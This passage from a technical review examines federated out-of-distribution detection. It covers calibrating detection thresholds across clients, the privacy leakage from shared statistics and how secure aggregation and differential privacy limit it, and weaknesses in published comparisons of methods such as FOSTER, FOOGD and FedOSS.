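Uneven weights reduce the amount of useful data, which the effective sample size measures:

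$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

If ten of a client's 100 samples have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.01, the effective sample size is only about 12. The theory also requires every kind of input at the target client to occur at the other clients, so a client with only ship images can't help calibrate one with only cat images.

Vejling and colleagues tested the weighting method on nine datasets, with 11 clients that each had 100 calibration samples. For a 90% target, average coverage ranged from 90.3% to 92.0%. With the method of Humbert and colleagues, it ranged from 84.2% to 90.2%, because that method ignores differences between clients. But on the only image dataset, a version of CIFAR-10, coverage missed the target by an average of 2.9 percentage points with weighting and 2.7 with local thresholds. Pooling may therefore bring little benefit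 to a client that already has 100 samples.

Wen and colleagues let the threshold vary between groups of inputs, and these groups may overlap. For instance, a federation could define one group as children and another as patients scanned on older machines. Clients would then summarise their scores separately for each combination, such as children scanned on older machines and children scanned on newer ones, so that no patient is counted twice.

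In a CIFAR-10 test with two classes per client, the groups were sets of predicted classes. A single global threshold averaged 90.2% coverage, but coverage ranged from 85.6% to 93.6% across groups. The group method narrowed this range to 90.2–90.6%. Its guarantee allows for a compression error of $\sin(\pi/\delta)$, where a larger $\delta$ means a more detailed summary. That error is 12.5 percentage points at $\delta = 25$ and 1.3 at $\delta = 250$, the value used in this test.

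The groups must be known in advance, so a rare kind of patient that nobody listed is not protected. In related work, *FedCF* (2025) examines gaps in coverage between groups, and *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models* (2025) uses generative models to adapt the label sets to individual inputs.

### Adding noise to protect the scores

Even a single score can reveal something about a client's data, so Humbert et al. and Plassier et al. offer versions of their methods with differential privacy, which limits how much any one sample can affect what a client sends.

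In the private version by Humbert and colleagues, a client divides the range of scores into bins and sends one bin chosen at random, with bins near the requested rank much more likely. The random choice could produce a threshold that rejects too many ID inputs. To prevent this, the server asks for a score further towards the OOD-like end, by

$$\left\lceil \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{B}{1-(1-\gamma\alpha)^{1/m}} \right\rceil$$

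ranks. Here $B$ is the number of bins, $m$ is the number of clients, $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With 100 bins, ten clients, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and a 5% error level, the correction is 22 ranks. That is a large shift for a client with 100 samples and a small one for a client with 10,000. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the lower detection threshold lets in more unknown inputs. Protocols that hide which client sent which message can reduce the correction by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{m}$.

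Plassier and colleagues instead adjust a shared threshold over many rounds. At a 5% error level, each detection score in the calibration data lowers the threshold by 0.95 units if it falls below it and raises it by 0.05 if it falls above. These adjustments balance when 5% of the scores lie below the threshold. Class weights change how much each adjustment counts, and clients add random noise to their updates before sending them. On ImageNet, more noise made coverage less reliable. As printed, the full algorithm also has clients send their raw scores to the server. This is probably a mistake, since the threshold updates don't require the raw scores and sending them would defeat the purpose of the noise.

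### Local and pooled thresholds in practice

*Energy-Efficient Hierarchical Federated Anomaly Detection for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) compares global and separate thresholds for a network of sensors. It recommends separate thresholds when the sensors' data differ strongly, but uses a global threshold in its experiments for simplicity.

A dental study gives some evidence of how unstable local thresholds can be, although its thresholds separate two known classes rather than in-distribution from OOD inputs. In *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular*, Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a wisdom tooth overlaps the nerve canal on an X-ray. Each of the eight clients was a separate set of images labelled by a different dentist.

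For models trained on a single client's data, the best threshold on the training images ranged from 0.009 to 0.339. Adding validation images to the tuning data changed one client's threshold from 0.181 to 0.957 and another's from 0.049 to 0.690. The validation sets had only 62 to 79 images each, so part of this instability may come from small samples. Models can also give their training images unusually extreme scores, which makes those images unreliable for setting the threshold.

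Thresholds tuned at one client also transferred badly. On a test set drawn from all clients, two of the local models had similar AUROCs of 67.4% and 68.7%. At their own clients' thresholds, one found 12.5% of overlaps and the other found 91.5%, but the second also raised false alarms on 61% of images without an overlap, compared with 3% for the first. (The caption of the results table says that local models kept these thresholds, although the discussion blames a single pooled threshold.)

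The study can't show how much the best threshold for one shared model varies between clients. Its tables for the centralised and federated models list the same eight thresholds as its table for the local models, which would be very unlikely if Rubak and colleagues had tuned the thresholds separately for each type of model.

For real deployments, Rubak and colleagues suggest that clients report sensitivity and specificity at a range of candidate thresholds, and that the server choose a compromise. In OOD detection, clients usually have no outliers, so they could report only how many of their ID samples fall below each candidate. The server could add up these counts to set a global threshold, to within the spacing of the candidates. It could also compare the counts to see which clients would get the most false alarms.

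### Few false alarms can still mean many missed outliers

Controlling false alarms on ID data does not guarantee that a detector will catch OOD data. A detector that gives every input a random score can meet a 5% false-alarm rate, but it will accept 95% of OOD inputs. A better calibration method can't fix this, because the calibration data contain no OOD inputs.

When the model is poor, conformal prediction keeps its coverage by including more wrong labels in its label sets, just as a weak detector keeps its false alarm rate low by accepting more unknown inputs. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Lu and colleagues, label sets at 90% coverage were 3.5 times as large with FedAvg as with centralised training.

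If client B were a hospital using its separate threshold, and 10 of its next 1,000 scans showed an unknown disease, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms, catch about six of the ten scans and miss the other four. Doctors could measure the false alarm rate by reviewing the rejected scans, but to estimate how many unknown cases the detector misses, they would also have to check a sample of the scans it accepted.

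## What do the shared substitutes reveal about private data?

Clients keep their images private, but they compute everything they send from those images. The table lists what four detection methods require beyond the weights shared in ordinary federated training.

| Method | What clients send | What all clients receive | The authors' position on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTER | Their personalised heads | A generator that the server trains from the averaged head | The method preserves privacy |
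| FedOSS | A personal classifier, and the count, mean and covariance of the outliers made from each class | Every personal classifier, and one pooled Gaussian per class | Sharing the statistics carries no leakage risk |
| FOOGD | A density model | The averaged density model | Reconstructing data from it is "extremely difficult" |
| FOCoOp | Global prompts, OOD prompts and class counts, instead of model weights | Averaged global prompts and selected OOD prompts | Federated prompt learning preserves privacy |

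None of these positions rests on a privacy proof or a simulated attack. Zhu and colleagues base theirs on the pooling rule in FedOSS, which shows that the server doesn't need the individual outliers but doesn't limit what the server can learn from the statistics it receives. Liao and colleagues argue that FOOGD, like other federated methods, exposes clients mainly by exchanging model weights, and they leave stronger protection to future work. Yang and colleagues, who developed FedPD, are more cautious. They consider detectors based on prototypes, which are typical feature vectors for each class, unsuitable for federated learning because uploaded prototypes may leak private information.

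Anyone with the averaged head could train the same generator that FOSTER uses, so the generator reveals nothing more than the head does. But if the generator's output resembles real features, as Yu and colleagues expect, each client learns roughly what other clients' classes look like.

### When a class mean is one patient's data

Suppose a hospital has one tuberculosis scan and sends the server a mean feature vector for each class. The tuberculosis mean is then the exact feature vector of that patient's scan. The hospital also sends a count of one for the class, which reveals that the mean describes a single patient.

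A second scan doesn't hide the features if the hospital sends their covariance as well as their mean. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a client held the features 1 and 3, which have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. Two numbers with that mean must be $2-d$ and $2+d$. Their variance is $2d^2$, so $d$ is 1 and the server can recover both. The same calculation works for 512-dimensional features. With three or more scans, many different sets of features fit the same mean and covariance.

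Repeated messages can still expose a single patient. If a hospital sends the sum of the feature vectors from 50 scans one week, and the sum from the same 50 scans plus a new patient's scan the next, subtracting the first sum from the second gives the new patient's feature vector.

In FedOSS, clients send statistics of outliers instead of real samples, but each outlier is a real sample's feature vector moved a few steps across a boundary. In the blood cell experiments, clients took a single step with a step size of 0.1. If a client made only one outlier from a class, the mean it sent could lie close to a real patient's features. The server also has the client's model, so it could partly reverse the step.

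A density model can memorise samples too. If FOOGD's model had learned its denoising task perfectly from a single feature vector $z$, it would output $s(\tilde z) = (z-\tilde z)/\sigma^2$ for a noisy copy $\tilde z$, so anyone with the model could compute

$$z = \tilde z + \sigma^2 s(\tilde z)$$

With a noisy feature of 2.5, $\sigma = 0.5$ and an output of −2, this gives 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, the original feature. The output of a model trained on thousands of samples points towards an average of many originals, so the calculation no longer recovers any one of them. A client with very few samples is closer to the first case, and the server receives that client's density model before averaging it with the others.

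### Rebuilding images and identifying patients

An inversion attack tries to reconstruct a scan from its feature vector, either by searching for an image that produces the same vector or by training a network to turn vectors back into images. Published attacks have rebuilt recognisable images this way. Features from early layers usually reveal more detail than those from late layers, which may reveal only the kind of object and its rough appearance.

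Ordinary weight updates leak as well. For one training sample with features $h$, the gradients for the final layer's weights $w_c$ and bias $b_c$ are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - y_c)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_c} = p_c - y_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives $h$. If a pneumonia scan has features (2, 1) and a pneumonia probability of 0.6, the gradients for the pneumonia class are (−0.8, −0.4) and −0.4, and their ratio is (2, 1).

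FedAvg clients normally train for many steps on many samples, so each update mixes the samples' contributions. Published attacks have recovered close copies of training images from updates computed on one image or a very small batch, and they generally do worse with larger batches and more local steps. Even so, knowing that a method exposes about as much as other federated methods is only weak assurance that client data stay private.

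A membership attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data. An unusually low loss on the scan suggests that it was, since models tend to fit their training data best. Unusual samples are often easier to identify than typical ones, because a model can't learn them from similar examples.

Other attacks estimate properties of a client's whole dataset, such as its class mix. FedOSS's personal classifiers make this easier because every client receives them. Training lowers a classifier's bias terms for classes that its client lacks, so one hospital might be able to tell that another has no tuberculosis patients. If clients report their class counts directly, FOCoOp's server can learn the class mix without an attack.

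### What secure aggregation can hide

Secure aggregation shows the server only totals because clients mask their values before sending them. Suppose three hospitals hold the values 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts. If the first and second share 20, the first and third share 5, and the second and third share 9, the hospitals send

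$$4+20+5=29, \qquad 7-20+9=-4, \qquad 1-5-9=-13$$

The secret numbers cancel in the total, which is 12. Real protocols draw them from a large range and let totals wrap around, so that each message on its own looks random. They also need a way to finish the calculation when a client disconnects.

The protocol works for any message that the server only needs to add up.

| Message | Is a total enough? |
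|---|---|
| FedAvg weights, including FOSTER's heads and FOOGD's density models | Yes |
| FedOSS's means and covariances | Yes, if clients send counts and sums of $x$ and $xx^\top$ |
| FedOSS's personal classifiers | No, because clients compare their separate predictions |
| FOCoOp's global prompts | Yes, if clients multiply them by their class counts |
| FOCoOp's OOD prompts | No, because the server selects individual prompts |
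| FedPD's models and lists of important weights | No, because the server aligns each client separately |
| A shared bank of features for nearest-neighbour detection | No, because the detector needs individual features |

FedOSS could remove the hospitals' names from the personal classifiers, but a hospital with an unusual mix of patients might still be recognisable.

A total can also reveal a single client's data. If only one hospital has tuberculosis patients, the federation's tuberculosis total is that hospital's total. In FOCoOp's main test, no two clients shared a class, so secure aggregation would have hidden none of the class-specific prompts. Secure aggregation therefore protects least when labels are most skewed, which is also when a detector most needs knowledge from other clients.

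### How much noise differential privacy needs

Differential privacy, which some threshold methods use to limit the influence of any one sample, has an exact definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one sample and any set of outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

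The $\delta$ term allows a small chance that the privacy guarantee fails. Suppose an attacker initially believes there is a 50% chance that a patient's scan is in the data. If we ignore $\delta$, the attacker's certainty can rise to at most 73% with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.995% with $\varepsilon = 10$.

Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, give the standard formula for Gaussian noise:

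$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and the sensitivity $\Delta$ is the largest distance that changing one sample can move the result. The formula is stated for $\varepsilon$ below 1, so the value of 1 used here is at the edge of its range.

Suppose a client shortens any feature vector longer than 1 to length 1, then averages 50 of them. Replacing one vector can move the mean by at most 2/50, or 0.04. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the Gaussian mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of $0.04 \times \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon \approx 0.19$ to each coordinate. Across 512 coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about 4.4, while the mean can't be longer than 1.

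Pooling makes the noise much smaller. The next table assumes that 100 clients each hold 50 samples of the same class and that the counts are public.

| What the server receives | Noise per coordinate | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One client's noisy mean | 0.19 | 4.4 |
| 100 separately protected means, which it averages | 0.019 | 0.44 |
| One securely pooled mean, with noise shared among the clients | 0.0019 | 0.044 |

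In the last row, each client adds a small amount of noise before masking its message. That noise is too small to protect the client alone, but the server sees only the total. This is why secure aggregation and differential privacy work well together. But pooling can't help as much with rare classes. If the whole federation has only 50 tuberculosis scans, the noise in their mean still has a length of 4.4.

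The calculation is for protecting single samples. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) also aims to protect single samples and doesn't try to hide whether a client takes part. Hiding a client's entire dataset would take far more noise. Even with 5,000 samples in the pool, replacing all 50 of a client's samples could move the mean by 0.02, so the noise would have a length of 2.2. Protecting only single samples may leave a client's class mix visible. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) notes that differential privacy alone doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that infer properties of a whole dataset.

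### Covariances are harder to protect

*Towards Federated Clustering* (2025) calculates sensitivities for feature vectors whose entries have absolute values that add up to 1. With $N$ samples in a class, one sample can move the mean by at most $2/N$ and the covariance by at most about $6.8/N$. The covariance also has far more entries to protect than the mean.

Replacing one of the 5,000 pooled vectors changes the average of $xx^\top$ by at most $\sqrt{2}/5000$. The noise needed to mask this change is only about 0.0014 per entry, but with 512 features it can shift the estimated variance in some directions by about 0.06. Since no vector is longer than 1, the true variances average at most 1/512, or about 0.002. Many estimated variances would therefore be negative, and the Mahalanobis distance would be meaningless without a correction such as heavy shrinkage.

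Compressing the vectors to 32 features would reduce the largest changes to about 0.016, while the average variance could be as high as 0.031. The random projection that Turazza and colleagues use to reduce communication could therefore also make private covariances more practical, though it would lose some detail in the features.

### Noise without a full guarantee

Several recent methods add noise to class means. In *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026), clients limit the length of each feature vector before averaging, as in the calculation above. The method then spreads the noise unevenly across features to preserve more information under the same privacy guarantee.

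Other methods leave gaps in privacy protection. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) sets the noise added to each class mean according to how far the client's own samples lie from that mean. As described, this adds no noise when a client has only one sample of a class, because that sample is the mean. The method also sends newly noised means in every exchange, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ each time. Under the simplest accounting rule, which adds up the $\varepsilon$ of each release, 50 releases based on the same sample would give a total $\varepsilon$ of 10.

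*FedDAP* (2026) calls its test a differential privacy analysis, but it sets the added noise directly at 0.005 per coordinate instead of calculating it from $\varepsilon$. For vectors of length at most 1, this much noise would meet the standard used above only for classes with at least about 1,900 samples.

*FedDP-PALD* (2026) acknowledges that its privacy guarantee covers the class means it releases but not the model updates that clients sent earlier. Clients can protect the weights they send by training with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits the size of each sample's gradient and adds noise to the sum. If FOSTER's clients trained this way, the guarantee would also cover the generator, because the server makes it from the protected weights. DP-SGD would be harder to apply to FOOGD, because FOOGD's MMD loss compares pairs of samples, so a sample's influence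 isn't confined to its own gradient.

A large $\varepsilon$ can permit real leakage. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) attacked models trained with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$. On the full datasets, they measured leakage equivalent to $\varepsilon = 6.5$ for handwritten digits and $\varepsilon = 5.0$ for CIFAR-10. They chose the starting weights to make the attack as strong as possible, which a dishonest server could also do in federated learning.

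### What private training does to detection

Private training could help or harm detection. Du, Jia and Song trained a network to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits, then used its reconstruction error to detect letters. They mixed some letters into the training images, so the network could learn to reconstruct the letters it was meant to reject. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting new letters, where higher is better.

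| Letters in training data | Ordinary training (%) | Private, noise 1 (%) | Private, noise 10 (%) | Private, noise 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 92.1 |
| 5% | 88.2 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 91.6 |
| 10% | 68.1 | 80.1 | 97.5 | 90.3 |

Noise kept the network from learning the letters, so it helped when the training data contained many of them. When the data contained few letters, strong noise only did harm. The experiment used one central dataset and no classifier, so we can infer little from it about how noise would affect MSP or FOOGD.

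The same effect could make a detector reject rare but known diseases. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019) predicts that private training will reduce accuracy most on rare examples, because such training limits how much a model learns from any one sample. If a federation has few tuberculosis scans, a privately trained model might treat new ones as unfamiliar.

Research on abstention, in which a classifier declines to answer when unsure, also suggests that privacy protection has a drawback. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) found that stronger privacy made classifiers worse at choosing when to abstain, even after accounting for their lower accuracy. The private classifiers could match the accuracy of ordinary ones only by answering considerably fewer questions. Some popular abstention methods also increased the risk of leaking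 private data. These tests covered mistakes on known classes, not inputs from new classes.

No published work appears to measure how differential privacy changes OOD detection in a federation. The closest federated evidence concerns classification. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, trained a fraud classifier across five simulated banks, each with 200,000 synthetic transactions. The average F1 score was 0.920 without differential privacy, 0.889 at $\varepsilon = 50$, 0.879 at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 0.791 at $\varepsilon = 1$. In a shorter experiment without differential privacy, models trained at single banks averaged 0.643, so federation may still be worthwhile under strong privacy.

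Every type of fraud in that study was known to at least one bank, so the figures don't measure how well new types are detected, and we can't infer that from them either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers. Detection first improved as classifiers became more accurate, then declined for the most accurate ones, and the best detector depended on how the classifier had been trained.

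## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

Published results for FOSTER on CIFAR-10 differ widely. In 2023, Yu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.9%, higher than that of any method they compared it with. In 2024, Liao and colleagues tested FOSTER alongside FOOGD on the same dataset and measured 77.4% at α = 0.1, below the 81.0% they measured for FedRoD, which has no special training for detection. FOSTER had a slightly better FPR95 than FedRoD (47.4% against 48.0%), but both FPR95 figures varied by more than a point between runs.

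### Why FOSTER's results differ

The 2023 average covers six sets of unknown images, while the 77.4% covers only cropped scenes. But four sets appear in both papers, and FOSTER's AUROC is lower in the later paper on all four.

| Unknown images | 2023, MSP (%) | 2023, FOSTER (%) | 2024, FedRoD (%) | 2024, FOSTER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped scenes (LSUN-C) | 90.4 | 93.3 | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| Shrunken scenes (LSUN-Resize) | 91.5 | 93.2 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
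| Scenes (iSUN) | 91.0 | 92.4 | 82.8 | 76.3 |
| Textures | 81.1 | 84.6 | 81.5 | 77.6 |

On cropped scenes, the method led ordinary training by 2.9 points in one experiment but trailed FedRoD by 3.5 points in another. The choice of unknown images can't explain this reversal, but the two experiments differ in several other ways.

| | FOSTER paper (2023) | FOOGD paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 10 |
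| Training images per client | 500 | 5,000 on average |
| Class split | Three classes per client | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 |
| Classes a client lacks entirely | 7 | About 4 |
| Classes that count as known | The client's own | Those of any client |
| Main competitor | The same kind of model, trained without outliers | FedRoD |

The definition of known classes probably matters least, because the unknown images in both tests come from outside collections. Neither test therefore penalises a client for rejecting another client's classes.

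The class split could matter more. Under a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1, a client has no images of about four classes and 1 to 50 images of about two others. FOSTER makes no outliers for those two classes, and the client's head has to learn them from very few examples.

Liao and colleagues also compared FOSTER with a different competitor, FedRoD. In 2023, FOSTER's competitor was MSP, which used the same kind of model, so the difference between their results measured the effect of the outliers. FedRoD has a shared classifier as well as a personal one, and Liao and colleagues didn't test FOSTER's model without its outliers. FOSTER could therefore have trailed FedRoD even if the outliers helped.

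The results at other levels of skew are mixed. At α = 5, nearly every client has every class, so FOSTER has almost nothing to generate. On CIFAR-100 it trailed FedRoD by 2.3 points of AUROC and 7.5 points of accuracy, which suggests a weaker underlying model. At α = 0.1, where a client lacks about half of the 100 classes, FOSTER led by 2.4 points of AUROC, as expected if the outliers help. On CIFAR-10, however, its deficit grew from 0.5 points at α = 5 to 3.5 at α = 0.1. Four missing classes may offer too little variety, but nobody has tested this.

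A direct test would be to train FOSTER with and without its outliers, alongside FedRoD, on both kinds of split and with both 10 and 100 clients. If the outliers help with three classes per client but not under the Dirichlet split, the split is the cause. If they help under both and FedRoD still performs better, the cause is the underlying model. If they don't help even in a repeat of the 2023 set-up, the original gain may have been chance, or the later implementation may differ from the original.

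### Five methods, five protocols

The five main federated methods all come with different tests.

| Method | Known data | Clients and skew | OOD data | Detection score | Metric and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTER | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10, DomainNet | 12 to 100; a fixed number of classes each, plus different styles on DomainNet | Textures and scenes; also CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 is known | MSP | AUROC and area under the precision-recall curve; plain mean over clients |
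| FedPD | Five digit collections; CIFAR-10 | 5; feature shift on digits, even split on CIFAR-10 | Held-out classes of the same data | An open-set classifier that builds on PROSER | AUROC; mean over clients on digits |
| FedOSS | Blood cells, endoscopy, organs | 8 or 16; Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | Held-out classes of the same data | An extra "unknown" output | Accuracy, F1, precision and recall; one global model |
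| FOOGD | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 10; Dirichlet, α from 0.1 to 5 | House numbers, textures, scenes | Norm of the density gradient; MSP for competitors | AUROC and FPR95; mean weighted by client size, three runs |
| FOCoOp | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, five smaller sets | 10 or 100; separate or overlapping classes, or Dirichlet | Mostly textures; also scenes and nature photographs | Maximum concept matching (MCM) | AUROC and FPR95; mean of three runs |

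Of the FOSTER, FedOSS, FOOGD and FOCoOp papers, only the FOOGD paper tests two of these five methods against each other. The others report beating different competitors under different conditions, so nobody can rank the five methods from their published figures.

Even within one paper, a change of set-up can move results by tens of percentage points. Liao and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 test of FOCoOp with 100 clients whose classes overlapped, a tenth of whom took part in each round. The FPR95 of PromptFolio, a competing prompt method, rose from 44.3% to 73.5%, while FOCoOp's rose only from 19.5% to 24.0%. FOCoOp kept its lead, but one test alone would not show how much PromptFolio's results depend on the set-up.

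### Unequal scores and thresholds

A comparison of training methods should use the same detection score for all of them. The FOCoOp tests and the comparison between FOSTER and MSP both do this.

The FOOGD tests use a new score for FOOGD but MSP for the competing models, which might do better with another score. Liao and colleagues partly addressed this by also trying energy and ASH with FedRoD, but they didn't rescore FedLN or FedATOL, the strongest competitors in the main tables.

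The ranking of methods can also depend on the metric. With CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown images, FedATOL had a higher AUROC than FedAvg (82.2% against 62.1%) but a worse FPR95 (85.4% against 80.0%). FedATOL is better at ranking known images above unknown ones overall, but it would accept more unknown images at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

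Zhu and colleagues used neither metric for FedOSS, instead measuring accuracy with "unknown" as an extra class. That accuracy depends on the threshold chosen for each competing method. In the endoscopy tests, the ordinary softmax classifier missed over 90% of unknown images. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also rejected more known findings. Without AUROC, it is unclear how much of FedOSS's lead comes from better separation of known and unknown images and how much from the threshold.

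Accuracy also depends on the share of test images that are unknown. Suppose detector A handles 95% of known images and 40% of unknown images correctly, while detector B handles 80% of each correctly. If a tenth of the images are unknown, A has an accuracy of 89.5% and B has 80%. If half are unknown, A drops to 67.5% and B stays at 80%. The FedOSS tests vary the number of unknown classes, so part of the difference in accuracy between tests could come from a change in the share of unknown images.

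### Simulated clients and real ones

Most of these experiments divide a public dataset among simulated clients. The exceptions are FedPD's digit test and FOSTER's DomainNet test, which give each client data from a different collection or in a different style. FOSTER's lead was smallest on DomainNet.

Using medical images doesn't make a simulated federation realistic. The blood cell images in the FedOSS tests all came from one hospital in Barcelona, which used one type of analyser, so the eight simulated clients have none of the equipment differences found between real hospitals. These images also show normal cells, and the third dataset shows organs, so the "unknown diseases" in both are healthy anatomy. Only the endoscopy images include medical findings.

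Another weakness of the organ data is that training and test images may come from the same patient's scan. Zhu and colleagues randomly divided images from only 201 patients into training, validation and test sets, and they don't mention keeping each patient's images in the same set.

*FIDAL* (Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni, 2026) uses a more realistic set of clients, dividing medical images by their real origin. The skin images come from four sites, the tissue slides from five centres, and the mammograms from four types of scanner. No patient's tissue slides appear in both the training and test sets.

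Like PromptGate, FIDAL chooses which images experts should label, so it screens training data rather than images from new patients. Each client fits a Gaussian to the features of its labelled known images, with a separate variance for each feature, and computes the likelihood of each unlabelled image under it. Otsu's rule then sets the threshold that best splits these likelihoods into two groups. The threshold doesn't need tuning by hand, but because the rule always produces a split, it would exclude some images even from a pool without outliers.

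FIDAL beat other detector-based methods by up to about 12 points of balanced accuracy. Methods of similar accuracy wasted at least 1.3 times as many expert labels on unwanted images. These are good results for labelling, but they don't measure how often a deployed model would detect an unknown disease.

The unwanted images also vary in realism. Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni added outside images until these made up nearly 39% of the skin and tissue pools. The unwanted tissue images all came from a single outside collection, so a filter might recognise the collection instead of the blood, bubbles or blur in its images. The mammograms needed no additions because skin markers, implants and other artefacts occur in them naturally. But a mammogram with a skin marker still shows breast tissue of a known density class, so the mammograms test the detection of changed appearances more than of new classes.

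### Unknown images that are easy to spot

A detector that rejects images of textures may still accept an image of an object it wasn't trained on, such as a frog. FOSTER's test with CIFAR-100 as the unknown data and the FedPD and FedOSS tests with held-out classes are harder than tests with textures. FOOGD and FOCoOp have no comparable test in their main results.

OpenOOD, a series of benchmarks for centralised detectors, reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. For CIFAR-10, it treats CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, and images of house numbers and textures as far. In its 2023 version, no detector came first on every dataset. A federated method that leads only on textures and scenes might not lead on near-OOD data.

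Rankings also depend on the network, as Krumpl and colleagues found in centralised tests. In the federated FOCoOp tests on CIFAR-100, FedOTP had a lower FPR95 than PromptFolio with CLIP's larger image encoder (38.2% against 44.3%) but a higher one with a smaller encoder (61.4% against 50.1%).

Some images used as unknown data belong to classes the detector is meant to recognize. One of LSUN's ten scene categories is bridges, which is also a class in CIFAR-100. When researchers use LSUN as the unknown data for CIFAR-100, a detector loses points for correctly accepting a bridge. In their FOCoOp tests, Liao and colleagues avoided a more serious overlap by switching the unknown data to scenes when the known data were textures.

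### What an average can hide

None of the headline results shows how the worst client fares. FOSTER's average AUROC of 90.9% over 100 clients could mean that every client is close to 91%, or that 90 clients are at 95.4% and the other ten are at chance (50%).

Weighting clients by size, as in the FOOGD tests, can hide poor results on small clients even more. In the FIDAL mammogram data, one type of scanner supplied 198,726 of the 222,700 training images, or 89%. Suppose a detector had an AUROC of 95% on that client and 60% on each of the other three. The weighted average would be 91%, while the plain average would be 69%. For FedOSS, Zhu and colleagues tested the global model on one common test set, so the results don't show differences between clients.

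Reporting results for each client separately would require enough unknown images at every client. The smallest mammogram client has 1,735 test images. If 4.8% had artefacts, which is the lowest rate in any client's training pool, that client would have about 83 unknown images. An FPR95 near 50% would then have a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gains in these papers.

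### Tuning on the answers

Researchers should choose a detector's settings using data that are not in the final test. FedOSS meets this standard for unknown classes because Zhu and colleagues removed them from both the training and validation data.

Liao and colleagues are less clear in the FOOGD and FOCoOp papers. They write that they ran the competing methods at their best settings, but don't say which data they used to choose those settings. The FOCoOp paper plots FPR95 for many values of its main settings, and calculating FPR95 requires unknown images. If those plots guided the final choice and used the test images, the results are too optimistic. Tuning the competitors in the same way would make the comparison fairer, but a hospital still couldn't tune a method this way for a disease nobody has seen.

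Picking the best of several settings can look harmless but still produce a small gain by chance. If ten settings are equally good and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, the best of the ten results will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Leads of one to three points, such as FOSTER's in 2023, are therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs, and Yu and colleagues' main tables give no standard deviations. Most of FOOGD's leads, however, are much larger than the variation between its three runs.

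Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni report each method at its own best round by default. This treats all methods alike, but it favors those whose results vary most from round to round. A real federation would also have to decide when to stop training without seeing test results.

### Few independent checks

The FOOGD comparison is the closest thing to an independent replication of FOSTER, although the researchers had a competing method and changed the set-up. Huang and colleagues later compared FedSDWC with FOSTER, but they almost certainly didn't run FOSTER again, because their detection results for FOSTER and other competitors match the FOOGD paper's exactly. The three papers therefore contain two separate tests of FOSTER, and the results disagree.

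There appears to be no published independent rerun of the detection tests for FedPD, FedOSS, FOOGD or FOCoOp.

No published study appears to test FOSTER, FedPD, FedOSS, FOOGD or FOCoOp on new patients from several real hospitals, with diseases that none of those hospitals had labelled. Recent studies with real clients mostly address other questions. The dental study by Rubak and colleagues separated two known classes, and PromptGate and FIDAL, which come from overlapping research groups, screen images for labelling.
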